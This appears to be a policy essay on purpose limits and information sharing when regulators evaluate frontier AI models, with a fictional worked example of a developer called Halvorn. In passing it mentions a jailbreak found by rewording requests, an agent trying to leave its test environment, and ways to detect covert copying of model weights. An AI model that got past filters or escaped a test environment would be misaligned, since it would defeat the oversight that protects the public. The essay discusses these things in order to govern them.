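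Agents in Minneapolis were similarly cautious that month. They had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a French flight student, and wanted to search his laptop. They didn't apply for a criminal warrant, partly because they feared that a refusal would make a later intelligence application look like an attempt to get around the criminal rules.

In October 2001 Congress relaxed the test, requiring only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. A year later a special appeals court held that the 1978 Act had never required such a strict separation.

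An AI agency could easily repeat this. An evaluator who found that a model gives workable help with a pathogen might hear from a colleague that test results can't leave the team, even though the statute has an exception for threats to life. To prevent that, someone in the agency must have a duty to answer questions about disclosure within hours, and the agency should treat an unjustified refusal to warn as seriously as an unjustified disclosure.

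### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were wary because the FAA can fine them and suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. NASA staff return the part of the form with the pilot's name and remove identifying details before they add a report to the public database.

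FAA regulations bar the agency from using the reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, so the protection covers leads as well as evidence. If the FAA learns of the mistake independently, for example from air traffic control, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and does not show that the pilot is unqualified, and if the FAA has not found a violation by the same pilot in the previous five years.

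The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, without removing the names.

Pilots and other aviation workers sent a few hundred reports a month at the start. They now send roughly 100,000 a year, and the total has passed two million. These figures don't prove that protection from enforcement caused the growth, because air traffic also grew and filing became easier. Many pilots also file as a precaution. The reports help identify hazards but can't show how common a mistake is.

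Denmark is a better comparison. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year when they risked punishment. In 2001 a new law gave them confidentiality and immunity for most mistakes if they reported promptly, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and substance abuse. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, and the air traffic service encouraged it, so the protection doesn't account for all of the sixtyfold rise, but the rise would be hard to explain without it.

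An AI regulator could copy the exceptions more easily than the anonymity. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, and any expert would recognise the Hugging Face breach even with OpenAI's name removed. Developers would have to rely on the rule against using their reports for enforcement. That rule makes most sense for near misses that a developer reports voluntarily, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. The regulator would need to keep its power to punish incidents that harmed someone, as the FAA does for accidents.

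The Danish figures also matter for compulsory access. A developer can't refuse an access order, but its engineers still decide how frankly to answer an evaluator's questions. They'll probably say less if they expect another agency to read her notes.

### The directive on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it would have struggled to comply otherwise. The directive came three days after the launch of Fable 5, according to RUSI's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which quotes the directive.

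The available evidence doesn't establish that officials used findings from voluntary tests to take a model off the market, though a developer could take this episode as a warning that they will. The justification RUSI quotes refers to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The immediate disagreement was about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which adversaries might have exploited. Neither the justification nor the disagreement shows who found the jailbreak or how Lutnick learned of it.

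The timing allows several explanations. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so an ordinary user or a security researcher could have found the flaw. The early review under Executive Order 14409 is an unlikely source, because the President had signed the order only ten days before the directive, and officials didn't finish the framework until August. The Commerce Department's testing centre is a more plausible source, since it already had a voluntary testing agreement with Anthropic. The department also issues export controls, so it is possible that testers passed a finding to the people who drafted the directive, all within the department.

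Even if the information came from voluntary testing, the government may not have misused it. Testers look for jailbreaks so that someone can deal with them, and restricting a dangerous model arguably serves the same purpose. Anthropic would have had a stronger complaint if the testing agreement had reserved such findings for repairs, or if officials had used the flaw as leverage in another dispute. According to RUSI, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the government designated the company a "supply chain risk" and Anthropic sued. That dispute is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of how officials used the jailbreak.

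A published, dated record of where the jailbreak report came from would settle what happened to Anthropic. Without one, other developers have to guess at what happened when they decide how much to show government testers.

### Seven controls and the signs that they are failing

The tax and surveillance cases suggest that officials can't rely on the wording of a purpose limit alone. The controls below make applying the limit part of officials' routine work. None has a long record with frontier AI, and the details are suggestions.

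| Control | How it works | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Source and purpose tags | Each document carries the access order, its stated purpose, the date and any promise to the developer. Notes and summaries keep the tag. | Most tags give the same broad purpose, or staff circulate summaries without tags |
| Separate teams | Evaluators don't work on other divisions' cases. One named contact handles questions between the teams. | The same people appear on both teams, or serious findings produce no questions to the contact |
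| Access logs the agency can't alter | A body outside the agency receives a record each time someone opens or copies a file. | Shared accounts, gaps, or large downloads that match no assigned task |
| A named official who approves onward disclosure | She signs each approval or refusal, with reasons, by a deadline. | She approves requests in batches, never refuses one, or leaves urgent warnings waiting |
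| Notice to the developer | The developer can object before the transfer. A judge receives the notice instead if telling the developer would endanger someone or alert a suspect. | Notices arrive after the transfer, or officials use the exception in most cases |
| Outside audit | An inspector samples transfers and checks the recipient's security. | The same problems stay open from one audit to the next while transfers continue |
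| Published counts | The agency reports requests, approvals and refusals by recipient and purpose, and counts urgent warnings separately. | Reports come late, categories keep changing, or refusals fall to zero |

Purpose tags are of little use if software checks only that someone has filled them in. The IRS, for example, checked only that the address field in ICE's file contained digits. An auditor could pick fifty documents at random and check whether the purpose on each tag would have justified collecting that document.

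Separate teams need a working way to pass information to each other, which the FBI lacked in 2001. They also need separate systems. ICE, the subject of Judge Talwani's finding, does both criminal and civil work, and its promise to use the addresses only for criminal cases offered little protection if it couldn't keep the two kinds of work apart. Before approving a transfer, the named official should ask the recipient to show who will be able to open the file.

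The workload of the official who reviews requests matters as much as her authority. If one person had spent a minute on each of ICE's 1.28 million requests, the work would have taken more than ten years of full-time work. An AI agency will receive far fewer requests, but a single one could cover every test log from every developer, so the agency should accept only requests that name one developer and one question. To guard against excessive caution, if she refuses to share information about a possible threat to life, her refusal should go automatically to the head of the agency the same day.

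Notifying the developer matters because it is often the only outsider with both the knowledge and the motive to challenge a transfer. In the tax cases, the challenges came from community organisations, unions and other groups, which first had to persuade the courts that they were entitled to sue. In September the appeals court approved sealed notice to a judge, which is a good model for cases where the developer itself is under investigation.

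TIGTA's work shows that an outside auditor can find a lot but may find it late. It raised the false addresses with the IRS in November and December 2025, and the IRS confirmed the problem, but ICE had already received the file in August. TIGTA also found that ICE had missed three successive deadlines between January 2024 and January 2025 for plans to fix security weaknesses that the IRS had identified in 2023. In July 2025 ICE submitted a plan without completion dates and said it advised its staff not to receive tax information directly. The IRS sent ICE the addresses the next month. ICE then missed another deadline in January 2026, and a partial government shutdown postponed the IRS's next inspection.

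A statute could prevent this by barring transfers to any recipient with overdue security repairs, except to deal with a threat to life. The auditor's findings would then have an immediate effect, even if nobody in either agency wanted to act on them.

Published counts should include requests as well as disclosures. The 1.28 million requests would have made any reader ask what had changed, while the 47,289 records disclosed might look modest for a country the size of the United States. The count of urgent warnings can help show whether an agency is sharing too little. If evaluators keep finding dangerous capabilities and the agency warns nobody for a year, its staff may have misread the limit, as the FBI's did.

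### Keeping a record of a secret test

Logs are hardest to arrange when the European Commission has a provider turn off its own logging. This keeps the test secret, but it leaves the provider with no record of what the testers took.

A third party that both sides accept could hold the log instead. Every hour, software would calculate a hash of the log, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. The developer would receive the hashes but not the log, so it would learn nothing about the queries. In a dispute, a judge could open the log, recalculate the hashes and compare them with the developer's copies. A mismatch would show that someone had edited the log. Matching hashes wouldn't prove that the log was complete, because the comparison can't reveal queries that were never recorded. The software should therefore start recording automatically whenever a tester connects.

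The developer could also keep a simple meter of how much data leaves its servers. The total reveals little about what the testers are asking, but a bulk copy of a frontier model's weights would stand out because they would probably fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. A provider could reasonably argue that the Commission doesn't need to switch the meter off. The meter wouldn't detect someone copying a page of trade secrets or taking the weights out slowly in small pieces. The clearest warning sign is a transfer on the developer's meter when the custodian's log shows no tester connected.

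## A worked example of one evaluation and five possible recipients

Halvorn is a fictional American developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, an office in Dublin, and shares that trade in New York and Amsterdam. Its model, the findings and the dates are also fictional. The EU rules are in force, but the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

In January 2027 Halvorn releases a model, Halvorn 5, in the European Union. The AI Office plans to test every new model in the Act's systemic-risk category for hacking skill, and has no reason to suspect this developer of wrongdoing. The official in charge writes down two questions. Can Halvorn 5, with its filters off, break into a hospital's network without human help? Could an outsider get hold of that unfiltered version?

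Her testers find five things:

- In 9 of 40 attempts, the model takes over a copy of a hospital network. Rewording the request also gets past the filters on the public version.
- Halvorn's test logs contain about 300 conversations from real users, with names and medical details.
- A comment in the logs says that no bank has bought the model, although Halvorn has told investors that several have.
- Download records show that a contractor abroad copied technical files from the Dublin office, possibly without a required export licence.
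- A search of the training data for hacking manuals returns the full text of 212 security textbooks that are still on sale.

### The European timetable

| Date in 2027 | Step | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 February | The Commission requests Halvorn's hacking tests and security records | Its own choice |
| Monday 1 March | Halvorn answers every question, but it has only tested the model with filters on | The deadline in the request |
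| Monday 15 March | After consulting the AI Board, the Commission adopts an access decision | Its own choice |
| 5 to 30 April | Testing for 20 business days | The access decision |
| Monday 7 June | The Commission sends its preliminary findings | Its own choice |
| Monday 28 June | Last day for Halvorn's written observations | The minimum of 21 days |

The official can show that Halvorn's information was insufficient, because it contained no results for the unfiltered model. The access decision repeats her two questions and is limited to what is needed to answer them, including the unfiltered model, the logs, the download records and a way to search the training data.

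Under the implementing regulation the European Commission adopted, each period starts on the working day after the event. Day 1 is therefore Tuesday 8 June and day 21 is Monday 28 June. If the findings had gone out on a Friday, the period would have started the following Monday.

Halvorn's engineers may want to attach the hospital exploit to their reply to show that their repair works. Under the same regulation, a document containing malware counts as not received. The Commission must give the sender a chance to correct the problem, but Halvorn's lawyers would do better to agree on a safe delivery method beforehand.

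According to the preliminary findings, Halvorn failed to assess a systemic risk, because it never tested the model without filters. The model's hacking skill isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of €20 billion, so it is €600 million. The missing export licence and the comment about banks can't justify any of that fine, because neither concerns a duty under the Act.

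28 June is 20 weeks after the first request and 75 days after the testers confirmed the hospital result on 14 April. If the danger is urgent, the Commission could instead order interim measures in April, using the missing tests as evidence of an apparent breach.

Refusing access could cost Halvorn more if the case concerned its chatbot rather than its model, because Article 101 sets no daily penalty for models. Under the Omnibus that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the AI Office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it resists an inspection or withholds information ordered by decision. For Halvorn, that is at most about €2.7 million a day, or €82 million over 30 days.

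### The same model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and Halvorn falls into the Act's highest tier. Halvorn's licensed verifier then runs the tests and makes the same five findings.

At noon on Wednesday 14 April, the verifier determines that the hospital result poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines "imminent" as "present or impending" but doesn't specify how soon the harm must occur. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by noon on Saturday.

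On Monday 19 April, the Secretary issues a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days, on 3 June. Halvorn can shorten this period by applying for a hearing. If it applies on 20 April, the Secretary must decide by 20 May, and the provisional order then lapses within seven days, by 27 May. A final order could replace it before then.

The Secretary also has three days to send the order and any technical assessment to four congressional committees. The finding therefore reaches Congress by 22 April, even if Commerce shares it with no other agency.

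If the verifier thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, the process is slower. After any supplemental report, Halvorn has seven days to describe its repairs, and the verifier has another seven to judge them. Halvorn wouldn't have to file an incident report just because the model can hack, since the bill counts only actual events, such as a theft of the weights or a loss of control, as critical safety incidents.

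If Halvorn withholds its logs from the verifier for 30 days, the penalty for that one violation can reach 30 × $1 million, or $30 million. Running the model for 30 days despite an emergency order could cost 30 × $10 million, or $300 million.

### Deciding who receives each finding

In the EU, the official first tells Halvorn what she intends to send, to whom and why, because *SEP* gives a company the chance to contest the transfer of its business secrets. Otherwise Halvorn might not find out, since its right to see the Commission's file doesn't cover the authorities' correspondence.

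She then chooses whether to send the full finding, a summary without the raw material, or a pointer, which names the company and the problem but includes no evidence.

**The finding about hacking capability** should go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The AI Act has no specific gateway for this, but warning ENISA serves the purpose of the evaluation, which was to find and reduce this danger. A summary of the method and the affected software is enough for a warning. The exact prompts would help an attacker if they leaked, so she withholds them unless ENISA has to reproduce the attack.

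In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce needs the full finding, because she must give Halvorn all the information behind her order if there is a hearing. She can probably send a summary to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency under the general rules on federal sharing, though the bill doesn't mention it.

**The users' conversations** are a matter for the Irish Data Protection Commission, because Halvorn's European office is in Dublin. The AI Office should consult the Commission, in line with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, but send it only a pointer, because no provision clearly covers sharing the logs. Meanwhile, the testers should mask the names in their own copy. In the United States, the equivalent step is to send a pointer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate whether Halvorn broke its privacy promises.

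**The comment about banks** should stay in the AI Office. It has nothing to do with hacking, nobody's life depends on it, and the AI Act provides no gateway for sharing it with the Dutch financial markets authority. Even a pointer would reveal something confidential about the company. If a Dutch judge asks for the comment in a criminal case, the Commission may have to help under *Zwartveld*. An investor who lost money would object, with some justification, that the Commission is withholding evidence of fraud. But using a power that requires no suspicion to police the stock market would be the general search that developers fear.

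The American verifier has no express power to report the comment either, because it may refer only breaches of the bill's verification rules. If it broke a confidentiality agreement by tipping off the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Halvorn could try to sue it, because the verifier's immunity is for losses from a catastrophe. But prosecutors at the Justice Department can request the logs and find the comment there.

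**The contractor's download** is harder to judge. If the files would help someone run Halvorn 5 without filters, the download is relevant to the official's second question and could spread the hacking capability. That justifies a pointer to the Irish export-licensing authority. If the files are unrelated to the model, she should treat them like the comment about banks.

In the United States, the export-control office is part of the Commerce Department, as would be the Under Secretary who receives the verifier's reports. The finding could reach the export office without leaving the department, and the bill doesn't stop the two offices from sharing it. But under section 8, no federal official may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. The export office could penalise Halvorn for the download, but it couldn't use an export directive to take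 the model offline because of the hospital result.

**The textbook finding** does not need to leave the AI Office in the EU, because the Office also enforces the Act's copyright duties for models. By analogy with *Dow Benelux*, its copyright staff should send Halvorn a new request that states the copyright purpose and use the answer as their evidence. The publishers would get nothing from the Office or from American officials, who could commit a crime by disclosing confidential details of the training data. The publishers would have to sue Halvorn and ask the court to order it to produce the records.

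The table shows the proposed result. "Unsettled" means that no statute or ruling clearly answers the question.

| Finding | European Union | United States, under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking capability | **Unsettled.** ENISA gets a summary. No express gateway, but the warning serves the evaluation's purpose. ENISA asks for more only to reproduce the attack. | The Secretary of Commerce gets the full finding through the compulsory referral. She needs fresh evidence to renew a final order. |
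| Personal data in the logs | **Unsettled.** The Irish Data Protection Commission gets a pointer, under the duty to cooperate. It obtains the logs under the GDPR. | **Unsettled.** The FTC gets a pointer without names, if Commerce can tie the transfer to its own work. It demands the logs itself. |
| Signs that investors were misled | **Unsettled.** The Dutch financial markets authority gets nothing without Halvorn's consent or a judge's request. The AI Act has no gateway, so the authority must find its own evidence. | The Justice Department can get the full material on request and needn't obtain it again. **Unsettled** for the SEC, which should get at most a pointer from Commerce and subpoena the records. |
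| Possible export-control breach | **Unsettled.** The Irish export-licensing authority gets a pointer if the files could spread the hacking capability. No gateway in the AI Act. It obtains the download records itself. | Commerce's export-control office could get the full finding, since the bill doesn't prevent it. A pointer is enough, and the office can demand the records itself. |
| Copied books | **Unsettled.** The AI Office's copyright staff get a pointer and need no gateway. They send a new request for evidence. | Publishers get nothing, as they have no gateway. They seek the records through a lawsuit. |

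The American column would change if Congress added the model clause proposed earlier. The Justice Department could then use the comment about banks only if securities fraud were on the list of offences and a judge approved. The export-control office would face the same restriction, because the clause also binds other divisions of the agency.

### If the regulator had suspected the fraud

Suppose a former employee had written to the AI Office in December 2026 to say that Halvorn had invented its bank customers. If the official had then told her testers to look for evidence of this, the comment would no longer be a chance discovery. In *Deutsche Bahn* the Court annulled the later inspection decisions but not the first. The hospital result would therefore probably stand, but anything the authorities based on the comment would be at risk.

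She should keep the letter from the testers and suggest that its writer contact the Dutch authority directly. That authority could then investigate without receiving anything from the evaluation. She should also keep a dated record of who has read the letter, because Halvorn will ask.

In the United States, one official's suspicion wouldn't invalidate a routine assessment that every very large developer undergoes, because under *Edmond* judges must look at the programme's purpose. Ordering an extra assessment because of the letter would be riskier for the Under Secretary. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows extra assessments to check earlier findings, see whether repairs have worked or monitor significant changes in risk, and none of these covers a tip about bank customers.

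The letter could also help prosecutors, because it would count as an independent source under the model clause if it reached the SEC before anyone there saw Halvorn's logs.

### If Halvorn had given access voluntarily

Suppose Halvorn invited the AI Office's testers in, without a formal request or an access decision. Article 78 still protects its secrets, because the officials obtained them while carrying out their tasks. But no decision states the purpose of the tests, so an agreement has to state it. Halvorn can also end the tests without risking a fine for refusing access. It might well want to on 14 April, the eighth day of testing, when the hospital result comes in. The official should have a draft access decision ready, along with a record of why the information she has is insufficient.

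Halvorn should read the European Commission's rules on voluntary documents before it offers any in formal proceedings. If a company volunteers documents, the Commission treats this as agreement that it may show them to the party under investigation. If Halvorn volunteered files for a case against a rival, the rival's outside lawyers could read them.

In the United States, Halvorn could volunteer for tests by CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. No verifier would be involved, so the 72-hour duty to refer an imminent risk wouldn't apply. The Justice Department's right to request the verifier's file and section 5's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act wouldn't apply either. The Secretary could still use the hospital result for an emergency order, because section 8 doesn't limit where her evidence comes from.

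Halvorn should therefore negotiate the permitted uses before testing starts. A reasonable agreement would allow CAISSI to use the results for repairs, urgent warnings and emergency orders, and require Halvorn's consent for anything else.
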